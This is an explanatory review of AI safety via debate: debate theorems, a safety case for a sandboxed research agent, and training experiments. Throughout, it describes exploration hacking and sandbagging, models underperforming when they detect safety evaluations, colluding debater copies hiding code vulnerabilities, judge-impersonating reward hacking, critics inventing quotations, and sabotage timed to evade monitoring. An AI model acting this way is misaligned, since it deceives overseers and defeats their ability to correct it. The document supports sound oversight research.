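The theorem on prover-estimator debate holds only if each player's payoff is very close to the best it could get. In the 2025 version by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the shortfall must be below ε/(2n), where n is the length of the question in bits. With an ε of 0.01 and a question of 1,000 bits, the limit is 0.000005. An honest Alice can count on an average payoff of only about 0.001, so the limit is about 0.5% of that payoff.

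A thousandth is still a fairly strong training signal. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare prover-estimator debate with a simple recursive debate in which Bob picks subclaims at random. If the full argument has n² steps, Bob may need on the order of a million recursive debates to catch a single flaw. Prover-estimator debate gives a usable signal after a number of debates proportional to n, here thousands.

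### Dominant strategies and Stackelberg equilibria

The guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only if Alice commits to a strategy before Bob chooses his. The proof requires this order because it constructs Bob by repeatedly playing a fixed Alice against herself. In an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium, Bob must have a nearly best reply to every strategy Alice could choose, and Alice must do nearly as well as possible given those replies.

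In training, however, both debaters keep changing. Bob may learn probabilities that the current Alice cannot exploit, but after her next update she may exploit a pattern in his errors and gain by lying until he adapts. To follow the theorem, developers would have to train Bob until he is close to his best reply before each substantial change to Alice.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers can use Alice's average payoff to tell whether training has succeeded, because a high payoff implies mostly correct answers. But the implication holds only if Bob is close to his best reply, since a dishonest Alice could also earn a high payoff against a badly trained Bob.

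The 2026 protocol of Li and colleagues does not depend on who commits first, because honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters, Alice and Bob. Li and colleagues expect this to make training much more stable. If developers run Bob as a fixed program, they only have to train Alice.

Honesty is "dominant" here in the fairly weak sense that it never does worse for Alice than lying, and does better only if Bob catches some of her lies. If Bob always picked the first subclaim, she could lie about the second without penalty. The sampling rule guarantees Bob a minimum chance of catching a lie, but it is not always his best reply, since if he knew which subclaim was false, he would pick it every time.

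The two guarantees also differ in scope. The one for prover-estimator debate holds only on average over questions, so the wrong answers it allows may all concern one subject. Brown-Cohen and colleagues believed in 2025 that an average-case analysis was necessary, but Li and colleagues, including Brown-Cohen, have since proved a worst-case guarantee, which covers each question separately.

### How many wrong answers a small slack allows

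Li and colleagues prove that an honest Alice wins every debate and that an honest Bob catches any wrong answer with probability at least ρ^(−d), where d is the number of levels in the argument. These two theorems imply a limit on wrong answers in near-perfect play. Let w be the share of questions that Alice answers wrongly, α her slack and β Bob's slack.

1. Complete honesty would win Alice every debate. Since she is within α of her best result, she wins at least 1 − α of them.
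2. An honest Bob would hold her to a win rate of at most 1 − w·ρ^(−d). Since the actual Bob is within β of his best result, she wins at most 1 − w·ρ^(−d) + β.
3. Both can be true only if w·ρ^(−d) ≤ α + β. Writing η for the combined slack α + β, this means that w ≤ η·ρ^d.

With a ρ of 4 and three levels, ρ^d is 64. If η is 0.002, up to 12.8% of Alice's answers can be wrong.

This much error can occur. Suppose Alice answers 12.8% of questions wrongly and Bob catches one wrong answer in 64, so she loses one debate in 500. Complete honesty would raise her win rate from 99.8% to 100%, a gain of 0.002, and training that doesn't respond to gains this small won't change her behavior.

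Repeating the debate makes a lie more likely to be caught, but each verdict then takes many debates. If Alice has to win 191 debates in a row on each question, an honest Bob catches a wrong answer at least 95% of the time. The same slack then allows only 0.002/0.95, or about 0.2%, of her answers to be wrong.

The improvement depends on a slack of 0.002 for the whole match of 191 debates, which is much harder to achieve than the same slack for one debate. If Alice carelessly loses one debate in 1,000, her slack for a single debate is 0.001. If these slips are independent, she loses about 17% of matches, and that match slack alone would allow about 18% of her answers to be wrong. Repetition therefore helps only if training makes her far more consistent.

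The calculation also assumes that an honest Alice can always win. If she cannot find a stable argument for 1% of questions, that 1% adds to the slack, and the limit rises to about 77% for single debates and 1.3% for matches. The human oracle must also be correct, because even occasional wrong rejections would make an honest Alice lose most matches and make the limit too high to be useful.

Near-perfect play also weakens the worst-case guarantee, because slack is an average over all training questions. If questions about security flaws make up 0.2% of training, Alice could answer all of them wrongly and stay within the limit, even with matches of 191 debates.

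### The four claims of the debate safety case

Buhl and colleagues need near-perfect play for their safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for instance by faking results. The argument rests on four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
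2. In any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps its error rate below a set limit during deployment.
4. An agent with that error rate cannot cause unacceptable outcomes.

Debate theorems mainly support claim 2. Claim 1 is that training reaches a point where neither debater could do much better with different weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Buhl and colleagues divide this claim into three parts, and the evidence for each has gaps.

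The first part is that efficient players exist. Training cannot find a strategy that no practical model could carry out. Buhl and colleagues want a proof that Bob needs at most a polynomial factor more computing power than Alice. Such a proof could still allow a factor too large to be practical, as the current bound on the estimator's work does.

Training must also have reached a local equilibrium, in which neither debater can gain by changing its weights slightly. The proposed evidence is that further training brings diminishing improvements and that the outputs look roughly reasonable. But both could also happen when the debaters are stuck.

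Finally, the local equilibrium has to be approximately global, meaning that neither debater could gain much even from a large change in strategy. Suppose Bob could expose false claims about software by finding the faulty line and then showing the judge an input that makes it fail. If neither step wins him anything without the other, small changes to his weights will not improve his results, and he may go on making vague objections while Alice goes on lying. Guan and Hou (2026) trained prover-estimator debaters in *When Debate Fails*, and the models either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play.

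Buhl and colleagues cite a result about tabular games as evidence that training could find a global equilibrium. In a tabular game, a table lists every strategy and its payoff, and a computer can find a Stackelberg equilibrium in time proportional to the size of the table. They call this weak evidence because debate is not a tabular game. There are 10^400 possible sequences of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, so the table would be impossibly large. Debaters learn by gradient descent, which adjusts their weights in small steps, and no comparable theorem covers it.

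Training may also be slow because some of a model's knowledge, such as rules of thumb learned from many examples, is hard to turn into arguments. If a wrong answer has a short, plausible argument and the right one needs an enormous tree of claims, early training may reward the wrong answer. Buhl and colleagues expect this problem to be especially common in AI research, where much depends on taste.

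Gradient hacking and exploration hacking could also keep training from reaching a global equilibrium. In gradient hacking, a model manipulates how training changes its own weights. Buhl and colleagues assume that a system only slightly beyond human ability could not do this. They consider exploration hacking the main danger, but describe this view as mostly a hunch.

### Exploration hacking

Debate training uses reinforcement learning, which can only reinforce what a model tries. Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* describes how a scheming model could exploit this by putting very low probability on some high-scoring actions, so that training never samples and reinforces them. If Bob knows a winning objection but uses it in only one in a million debates where it would work, a training run with 100,000 such debates has about a 90% chance of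 never sampling it. His results would then level off, just as they would if he had nothing more to learn.

Debate's zero-sum rewards discourage collusion, because a debater who exposes a flaw wins at the other's expense. But the debaters may be copies of one model with the same hidden aim, such as keeping a vulnerability in the company's code, and both may keep quiet about it. Brown, Kirch and colleagues analyze this kind of collusion in a September 2026 post. They expect its success to depend greatly on whether either debater ever slips, since even one slip gives training an honest move to reward.

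Buhl and colleagues want what they call exploration guarantees, which are evidence that the debaters are not passing up large rewards. This avoids having to define or detect scheming. They do not yet know how to get such guarantees, but suggest six approaches, each with a possible weakness.

| Approach | What it could show | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Train another model to predict the reward from further exploration | Whether large rewards remain untried | Its training data may come from debaters who were already withholding moves |
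| Take the best of many attempts by a trusted model | A minimum that the debater should be able to reach | The trusted model may be too weak to find the withheld moves |
| Derive a formal explanation from the model's internal workings | Whether training stopped at an equilibrium or because exploration failed | Researchers would first need such explanations for large models |
| Study how the weights respond to small changes in the training data | Whether some extra data would raise the reward unusually fast | There may be an innocent reason for a fast rise |
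| Build models that withhold moves on purpose | Which remedies work on them | A model that does so by its own choice may be harder to correct |
| Train Bob further while Alice stays fixed | Whether a better Bob would reduce Alice's reward | Bob may keep withholding the same moves |

Training Bob further comes closest to measuring a quantity in the bound above. If this lowers Alice's win rate by two percentage points, Bob's slack was at least 0.02. If her win rate doesn't change, his slack may be small, or he may still be holding back.

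Buhl and colleagues also hope for a method of finding contexts in which a model would answer differently, because those answers could reveal what it withholds elsewhere. But exploration guarantees help only if the judge is reliable. If the judge makes mistakes that debaters can exploit, thorough exploration would teach them to do so.

AISI asks instead for a protocol in which debaters gain nothing by withholding information. One of its ideas is to let debaters extend an answer that is correct but incomplete. If Alice mentions two of the three bugs she knows about, Bob could earn a reward by adding the third. This would give each debater a reason to say what the other leaves out, but it would fail if both agreed to ignore the third bug.

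### Models built to resist training

To study exploration hacking, Jang, Falck and colleagues trained a language model with 14 billion parameters to do badly on certain tasks (*Exploration Hacking*, 2026). They then rewarded it for doing well and measured whether the skill came back.

The effect of new training depended on how the model did badly. On multiple-choice biosecurity questions, one version had learned to choose wrong answers, and new training raised its accuracy from 25% to more than 50%. Another had learned to choose the shortest answer, and its accuracy did not rise, even though it followed its rule less reliably (80% of the time, against 95%). The training algorithm compares several responses to the same question and reinforces the better ones, so it has nothing to compare when a model always gives the same response.

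A model can also resist training selectively. Jang and colleagues trained a model to write faulty code when it saw a sign that the task was a safety evaluation. Its code passed about 65% of test cases without the sign and about 20% with it. When this initial training was strong, new rewards did not restore the model's performance on tasks with the sign, while its other code remained good.

These models were easy to catch. Another AI model could distinguish their work from that of merely less capable models. Adding a little random noise to the weights also exposed them, because it temporarily improved the suppressed skill while ordinary performance only declined.

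Training on examples of good work, which does not rely on exploration, soon restored the skills. For the coding tasks, the researchers took these examples from a smaller model and kept only its best work. Selecting good examples would be harder in debate, because there may be no one who can tell which are good when the question is too hard for people to judge.

Jang and colleagues also tested whether leading models would do this without special training. Models told only that they were in training rarely resisted deliberately. When the researchers also encouraged strategic reasoning and suggested how to underperform, Gemini 3.0 Pro's accuracy fell by up to 58 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by about 45. However, many models underperformed out of caution about dangerous information rather than to avoid retraining.

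In a further test, 12 models could learn about their training from files. The judge model classified 18% of responses as exploration hacking when the files contained minimal information and 23% when they contained full information. Many models reasoned about the training but did not act on it. The two named models date from 2025, so the results may not apply to the stronger models available in late 2026.

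Fine-grained rewards made resistance harder. A program can pass some tests and fail others, so two attempts rarely score the same, and training can reinforce small improvements. This may favor prover-estimator debate, whose payoffs depend on the size of Bob's errors, over protocols in which each debate ends in a win or loss. Jang and colleagues did not test either kind of debate.

### Withholding in debate

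Brown, Kirch and colleagues reported two experiments on debate itself in a companion post. In the first, an AI critic had to say whether another model's answers were true. They first trained the critic to defer to the other model on health questions, then rewarded it for correct verdicts. They varied how often the judge penalized the critic for accepting a lie about health, from 10% to 100% of the time. Rejecting lies was always the better strategy, but only by a small margin when the judge rarely penalized accepting them.

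The critic caught only 8% of the health lies at the start. With a perfect judge, it caught roughly three quarters by the end and was still improving, while a critic that had not first been trained to defer caught about 90%. The deferential critic stayed further behind when the judge was weaker. The design cannot separate the effect of smaller penalties from that of noisier ones. Even so, the result is worrying for the protocol of Li and colleagues, where a single debate may catch a lie only one time in 64, less than a sixth of the catch rate of the weakest judge in the experiment.

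The second experiment used full debates between copies of one model that had learned to answer every kind of question wrongly. During debate training, the model was instructed to keep giving a fixed answer to health questions, about 14% of the total, and to answer the rest normally. Accuracy recovered well on the other questions but much more slowly on health, especially in longer debates.

This happened mainly because training on other subjects no longer carried over to health. Although it first looked like successful collusion, the debaters agreed with each other less often on health questions than on others, and the judges often noticed and penalized their attempts to answer badly. Both groups recovered at the same rate when health questions made up half of the training, but health accuracy hardly improved when there were none. Without the instruction to underperform, training on other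 subjects improved health answers almost as much as training on health itself.

The researchers call this generalisation splitting. It means that a model can keep a bad habit without being good at hiding it. They identify five things that have to happen before training removes a habit:

1. Training includes situations that bring out the habit.
2. The model sometimes departs from it.
3. The departure changes the reward.
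4. The algorithm turns that change into an update of the weights.
5. The update carries over to other situations.

In the second debate experiment, only the last of these failed. For claim 1 of the safety case, this means a plateau in average reward is poor evidence of equilibrium, because a rare subject may still lag far behind. More training on that subject can help, but the researchers knew which subject to choose because they had written the instruction. The experiments used fairly small models and multiple-choice questions, and did not test realistic remedies.

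Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* predicts that the difficulty of training models to stop underperforming will vary by field. It could be easy in some fields, while in others there may be little hope, although countermeasures would still reduce the overall risk.

### Debaters of unequal skill

An equilibrium covers only the strategies each debater can carry out. If Bob is too weak to find Alice's errors, he will miss them even when he plays as well as he can and his slack is zero. If his chance of catching a lie is one in 640 instead of one in 64, a combined slack of 0.002 no longer limits wrong answers.

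Bob can be much weaker than Alice in Li and colleagues' protocol, but prover-estimator debate requires him to have more computing power than she does. AISI asks whether a protocol could achieve honesty with a less powerful Bob. Using two copies of the same model is a simple way to make the debaters equally skilled, but it also makes them more likely to share aims and be able to collude.

### From a low error rate to safe deployment

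Even if claims 1 and 2 hold, a low error rate makes an agent safe only where a few errors do little harm. Buhl and colleagues therefore put their agent in a data center with no outside connection. The agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and returns a research paper. The company then resets the data center. Debates assess every action and training continues throughout, so the harm the agent can do before the next update has to be small.

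Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each period and 0.2% of them are bad, or about two on average. If sabotage requires ten bad actions and errors are independent, the agent will take at least ten in only about one period in 20,000. At an error rate of 12.8%, it would take about 128 in a typical period.

A scheming agent's errors would not be independent. Over 500 periods, an average error rate of 0.2% allows 1,000 bad actions, enough to fill one whole period. Continued training is meant to stop the agent from saving its bad actions for a single period, but it works only if the debates detect them. The resets make it harder to spread a plan over many periods. Buhl and colleagues warn that copies of the agent might still coordinate without communicating, because they are the same model.

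Before using a paper, the company would also have a separately trained version of the model debate the paper several times, and would accept the paper only if it passed every debate. These debates add little protection against an error that the debaters or the judge make every time.

The argument fails where a single bad action could be catastrophic, because training after the action comes too late. Here, Buhl and colleagues suggest generating several actions and debating them before the agent carries one out. They think this would reduce the risk, but not enough to make the argument work.

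## What debaters learn in training

The first experiments that trained language models to debate used reading-comprehension questions with two options and assigned each debater an answer to defend, which was the wrong one half the time. An early attempt, described in the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023), did not make judges significantly more accurate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that their training did. Because the answers were assigned, neither experiment could show whether training leads a debater to choose better answers, which is the purpose of the 2018 proposal.

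### Training against a weaker judge

In August 2026, Google DeepMind published *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a study in which Alice chooses her own answer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model supplies the reward. In this study that model, the judge, was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the held-out test problems. The model in training started slightly below that and quickly passed it.

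The researchers compared three sources of reward:

- The judge reads Alice's solution and decides whether her final answer is right.
- Bob, played by the same model with a different prompt, writes a critique of the solution, and the judge reads both.
- A program compares Alice's answer with the correct one, which gives a rough ceiling for the other two.

The judge voted eight times on each solution. Alice's reward was the share of votes she won and Bob's was the rest, so six votes out of eight gave her 0.75 and him 0.25. The first two versions used the correct answers only to measure the results.

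| Source of reward | Alice's peak accuracy on new problems | What happened after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy held |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | Accuracy held |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers, a gain of only two percentage points. The researchers consider this gain less important than the decline in accuracy that came with further training. A developer who has no correct answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, which makes the method hard to use.

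To track the judge's reliability, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right answers that it rejects. Suppose Alice answers 75 of 100 problems correctly, and the judge accepts 73 of those answers and 20 of her 25 wrong ones. The judge is correct 78% of the time, but its MCC is only 0.29 because it accepts nearly everything. In the runs without a critic, the MCC fell steadily while Alice's reward rose. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer.

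When trained without Bob, Alice learned to write remarks in the voice of the judge or an opponent. About 90% of her solutions contained such remarks by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When trained with Bob, Alice did not learn to write these remarks, although she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

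Such tricks carry over easily to new problems. When the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems, the model that learned from correct answers did much worse on new problems than on familiar ones. The gap grew far less for the model that learned to convince the judge. This is probably because the judge has the same weakness on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could affect a model's behavior on all the others.

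The comparison has some weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The figure for correct answers comes from a single run. Debate training also used a learning rate four times lower, to keep the two players stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Slower learning may have delayed some of the judge hacking rather than prevented it. A run without a critic at the same low rate would help show which happened. However, Alice's accuracy in the debate runs leveled off about 40% of the way through training and did not fall afterwards.

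The researchers also matched each version of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Alice stopped improving consistently about 40% of the way through training and Bob about 25%, and the two did not clearly cycle through strategies. This pattern would be expected near an equilibrium. But because the opponents came from nearby points in training, the test could not reveal a much better strategy that neither player had tried.

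### Why the critics took over

Debate worked only after the researchers limited the length of Bob's critiques. In early runs the critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favored length. According to a post by the same team, Alice's accuracy then collapsed.

The collapse makes sense because Alice learns from differences in reward between her attempts. If a right solution wins six of eight votes and a wrong one wins two, the right one earns 0.5 more reward. If Bob can get the judge to reject both, they earn the same reward, so Alice has no difference to learn from.

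Bob has two advantages. He reads Alice's solution before he writes, so he can adapt to it, while she has to write something that will survive any critique. He also earns more whenever the judge votes against her, even if she is right. Some runs prompted him to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, and others prompted him to make the strongest case against her. With either prompt, he often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. Many of his objections were to steps Alice had skipped, but he also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

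The team accepts some of this by design. After training, developers keep only Alice's first answer, and the post compares Bob to a defense attorney who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. His lies do no direct harm as long as the judge still accepts right solutions more often than wrong ones. The team was less comfortable with his use of bold type, capital letters and announcements of a "catastrophic" flaw.

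The researchers tried limiting critiques to 50, 100 and 150 words, deducting reward for longer ones, but did not limit Bob's private reasoning. Accuracy was similar at all three limits. At 150 words, Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, but Alice's accuracy stayed stable.

With a 150-word limit, Bob cannot fully explain some real errors. If he finds one of these, the judge may accept a wrong solution, and training will then reward Alice for it. It is also unclear how developers would choose a limit for problems where they have no correct answers. They would notice if Bob won almost every debate, but not if he won slightly too often.

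Bob may struggle to convey the truth even when he knows it. In a separate experiment, the researchers kept Alice's solutions fixed and trained Bob with the correct answers. He learned to label solutions as right or wrong well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or may have changed too rarely in response to his arguments. The theorems don't include the step of persuading the judge, because an honest debater in them wins by finding a checkable false claim.

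### A weaker judge and a dishonest prompt

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. Without a critic, Alice hacked this judge even faster. A critique slowed the decline in her accuracy, and adding a rebuttal from Alice slowed it further. With all three turns, her accuracy nearly matched what she reached with the normal judge and two turns. The rebuttal did not help the normal judge.

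The debaters' speeches got worse while the judge's verdicts improved. Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem, and she replied with capital letters and counter-accusations. Yet the judge focused more on the mathematics when it saw the rebuttal. The researchers treat this as only tentative evidence that extra turns help, because they had hoped for a different style of argument from the debaters.

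In another test, the researchers prompted Alice to give a wrong final answer. At first she did, sometimes revealing that she was supposed to be wrong. Training brought her accuracy back to about its usual peak with or without a critic, and the judge was again more reliable with the critic. With the weakened judge, the researchers also prompted Bob to argue for the wrong verdict. Alice's accuracy still recovered, but Bob continued to convince the judge of errors he had invented.

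The researchers call this a fairly mild test. Solving the problem was probably the easiest way to earn reward, so the model only had to stop following an instruction. When Brown and colleagues first trained a debater to answer wrongly and then told it to keep answering wrongly on one subject, its accuracy recovered much more slowly on that subject than on the rest.

### Why other experiments disagree

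Kenton, Janzer and colleagues compare their results with similar training runs by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which Alice's accuracy rose while the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. Both can happen at once. For example, if the judge accepts 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, Alice still gets more reward on average for right answers, even though the judge rejects most of them.

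The two studies differ in several ways, so comparing them cannot show which difference kept the critic in check. Wells and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, on easier problems. The model could already solve most of them, and the judge could already grade most of them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think this is why Wells's team limited the debaters' reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments), which made the task harder again. In their own study, the model still had to learn both to solve the problems and to criticize solutions.

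A second disagreement is about whether the critic needs training at all. Gould and colleagues (2026), of the research group Arcadia Alignment, studied this without training any model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, at a cost of about $500. A weaker model judged every combination. The researchers then calculated what would happen if a player wrote n versions and used the one that the judge rated best for that player. If a pool holds N versions, this rule picks the one ranked r-th from the bottom with probability

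(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n

With 50 solutions and n = 10, the judge's favorite comes up 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a random choice. Raising n simulates further training.

On programming problems and formal proofs, selecting the solutions the judge preferred made Alice less accurate. Adding a critic that had only been prompted reduced this loss of accuracy, and also selecting the most effective critiques made no further detectable difference. On visual puzzles, selection improved Alice's accuracy even without a critic. Adding a rebuttal helped on programming and puzzles but hurt on formal proofs, where giving Alice more tokens to think with worked better than debate.

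At DeepMind, by contrast, preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than runs without one, and the researchers concluded that Bob has to train alongside Alice. The difference may come from how much Alice can learn. In the best-of-n method, she gets a handful of tries at each question separately, while in real training she practices on thousands of questions and can find a trick that works on all of them, such as impersonating the judge. A fixed critic cannot adapt to it. Gould and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect tricks that carry over between questions. Their main results also come from only 28 questions, and the estimates became noisier as they selected critiques more strictly, so they could have missed a modest benefit from training the critic.

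*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examines when an untrained critic is useful. The critic said whether it agreed with the solution and argued for that view, whereas DeepMind's training rewarded Bob for votes against Alice even when she was right. The researchers compared the judge's verdicts with and without the critic, using a score that gives equal weight to recognizing right answers and wrong ones.

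| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in the judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Visual logic | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Visual logic | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (could be chance) |

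In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good, and the judge tended to summarize the objections without checking them. Because these two differences occurred together in all five pairs, the results don't show which one matters more. The benefit came mostly from judges accepting wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points. Speeches after the first critique made no measurable difference.

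A June 2026 update to *When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added mathematics problems and concluded that a judge needs some minimum level of ability to benefit from debate. This seems to conflict with DeepMind's finding that a weaker judge gains more from extra turns. However, DeepMind's weakened judge was a fairly capable model given no room to think, while the judges that gained nothing in Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's study were weaker models to begin with. The debater and judge in each of the five original pairs came from the same developer, and the discussion under the post raises the possibility that a critic from the judge's own model family misses the same errors as the judge.

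The results on rebuttals vary too. Rebuttals made no measurable difference in the five original pairs or with DeepMind's normal judge, but they helped DeepMind's weakened judge, whose critic had learned to bluff. Gould and colleagues found that rebuttals helped on two kinds of task and hurt on the third, formal proofs. Rebuttals may be useful mainly as a defense against bad critiques, in which case experiments without training would tend to underestimate their value. That would not explain why they hurt on formal proofs.

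### Cooperation as an alternative

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, propose that debaters work together to resolve their disagreement instead of competing to win. Two models start with different answers. In each round they identify the crux, the point on which their disagreement depends, and each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or run out of rounds, and a weaker model gives the final verdict. On difficult exam questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% of the time with a debate in which neither side could change its answer.

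Cooperation has an advantage over debate with fixed positions largely because the models can agree on an answer. Suppose they agree on the right answer half the time, agree on the wrong one a quarter of the time, and disagree the rest of the time. A judge who accepts any agreement and otherwise tosses a coin will be right 62.5% of the time. In a debate with fixed positions, the models never agree, so the same judge will be right 50% of the time. Jiang and colleagues prove that cooperation does better when the judge is weak enough and the models' confidence matches how often they are right.

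Jiang and colleagues studied a different question from DeepMind. They did not train the models, and they assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably. They write that a fundamentally dishonest model would threaten both methods equally. Training may change that balance, because if the judge's approval became the reward, two cooperating models could both earn it by agreeing on whatever the judge finds plausible. Neither would gain by objecting, as a debater would. The result is good evidence for consulting two honest models this way, but it provides little evidence about how to keep models honest.

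### How the trained games differ from the theorems

The debate games researchers have used for training leave out most of what the recent theorems rely on. Guan and Hou came closest to including it when they trained models in prover-estimator debate on questions about long passages.

| | DeepMind's debate | Guan and Hou's debate | Prover-estimator theorem | Protocol of Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
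| Depth of recursion | None | A few levels | Any fixed number of levels | Any fixed number of levels |
| Turns | Two or three in all | Subclaims, then probabilities, at each level | Subclaims, then probabilities, at each level | Subclaims, then Bob's choice of one, at each level |
| Stability check | None | None | No separate check, but an honest Alice needs a stable argument to be sure of a positive payoff | Bob computes ρ and rejects fragile arguments |
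| Judge | A weaker AI model that reads the whole exchange | Stronger AI models that assess simple claims | Human oracle that settles the last claim | Human oracle that settles the last claim |
| Correct answers | Used only to measure results | The AI judges' labels train the estimator | The oracle is correct by definition | The oracle is correct by definition |

The lack of recursion makes the judge's task much harder. DeepMind's judge has to decide whether Alice's final answer is right, and finding a bad step doesn't settle that, because a solution with a bad step can still reach the right answer. To be certain, the judge would have to solve the problem itself. In a recursive debate, it would only have to decide whether the disputed step is correct.

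Bob also has a different role in the newer protocols. The critics in these experiments won with long speeches, capital letters and invented quotations. In prover-estimator debate Bob only reports probabilities, and in the protocol of Li and colleagues he only rejects an argument or picks a subclaim. He never addresses the judge in either protocol, so these tricks would not help him. Alice still writes the claim that the judge sees at the end, so she could try to exploit its wording. The need to limit critics is therefore an objection to the debates that researchers have trained, but a much weaker objection to the newer protocols.

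The experiments also use AI judges instead of people, which may change the results. Carro and colleagues found that debate made people more accurate but had mixed effects on AI judges.

### The attempt to train prover-estimator debate

Guan and Hou used copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model as prover and estimator. They updated the estimator in every round of training and the prover in every fifth round, which roughly follows the order of play in the theorem. Stronger models checked the claims at the end, and training penalized the estimator by the squared difference between its probabilities and the labels from those checks.

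Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's errors fluctuated without a steady decline, and in a sample debate it gave probabilities near 50% at every level. The prover's behavior barely changed, and its average reward was usually negative. Its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better, and training the largest for 120 rounds took four days.

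Guan and Hou conclude that the theorem's rewards do not translate into something ordinary training can learn, and that the failure is structural, not a matter of scale. The evidence for this is weak. A model that cannot break a claim into relevant parts does not meet the theorem's conditions, so its failure cannot test the theorem. They also list small models and shallow trees among their limitations, and did not test obfuscated arguments. The estimator learned from labels instead of from winning or losing the game, so its rewards also differed from the theorem's. The experiment does show that incoherent subclaims make the labels noisy, which makes the probabilities harder to learn and leaves the prover with little to learn from. Guan and Hou suggest fixing these problems one at a time, by first making the labels reliable, then collecting good subclaims, then training the estimator alone.

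### Which predictions researchers have tested

The general prediction from 2018 that competition can give Alice better feedback than a judge working alone is the best supported. DeepMind's study supports it for mathematics problems with short final answers. The prediction that a longer debate lets a weaker judge settle harder questions has only indirect support. Each extra round in the theorem narrows the dispute, while an extra round in the experiments adds another speech about the whole solution.

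Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose Alice's average payoff as a sign of successful training. In DeepMind's runs without a critic, however, that payoff rose while her accuracy fell. The theorem rules this out by assuming that the human oracle is never wrong, so the payoff would be informative only if the judge's answers to the final small questions were very hard to manipulate.

The more specific predictions remain untested. No experiment has tested whether stable arguments win and fragile ones lose, or whether Bob can protect himself from an obfuscated argument by giving suitable probabilities. Researchers have not compared a trained Alice's rate of successful lies with the limit set by ρ. No one has reported training runs for the October 2026 protocol of Li and colleagues.

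That protocol should be easier to try than prover-estimator debate, because an ordinary program can play Bob and only Alice needs training. In a first experiment, researchers could plant one or several hidden faults in a computer program. Alice would claim that the program is correct, split the claim into subclaims about its parts, and defend whichever one Bob picks. The researchers could then check whether she loses as often as the theorem requires. They would first need a model that can produce relevant subclaims and an aggregator that gives the right verdict when those subclaims are true, which is where Guan and Hou's attempt failed.

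## How research groups choose among the problems

Only a few groups work on debate, so their choices largely determine which of its assumptions get tested. In 2025, AISI made the most systematic attempt to divide up the work. Several of the people behind it have since left for Resolution, a new nonprofit. Google DeepMind and university researchers have produced most of the recent results.

### AISI's plan of 2025

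UK AISI's alignment team set out its agenda in May 2025. It argued that researchers tend to pick problems that are theoretically appealing or easy to test, and neglect others that matter more to the system as a whole. Its remedy was to begin with a safety case:

1. Sketch the argument a developer would need to make that a trained system is safe.
2. Find the steps that lack evidence.
3. Restate each gap as a problem that a specialist in an existing field could solve without knowing the whole argument.
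4. Pay specialists to work on those problems.

The debate safety case by Buhl and colleagues was the first sketch, and its gaps led to questions for several fields. Complexity theorists could improve the protocols, learning theorists could study whether training reaches an equilibrium, and cognitive scientists could study the judges. The team thought that most of the existing problems were independent of one another, and that the problems could occupy ten times as many theorists as were then working on alignment.

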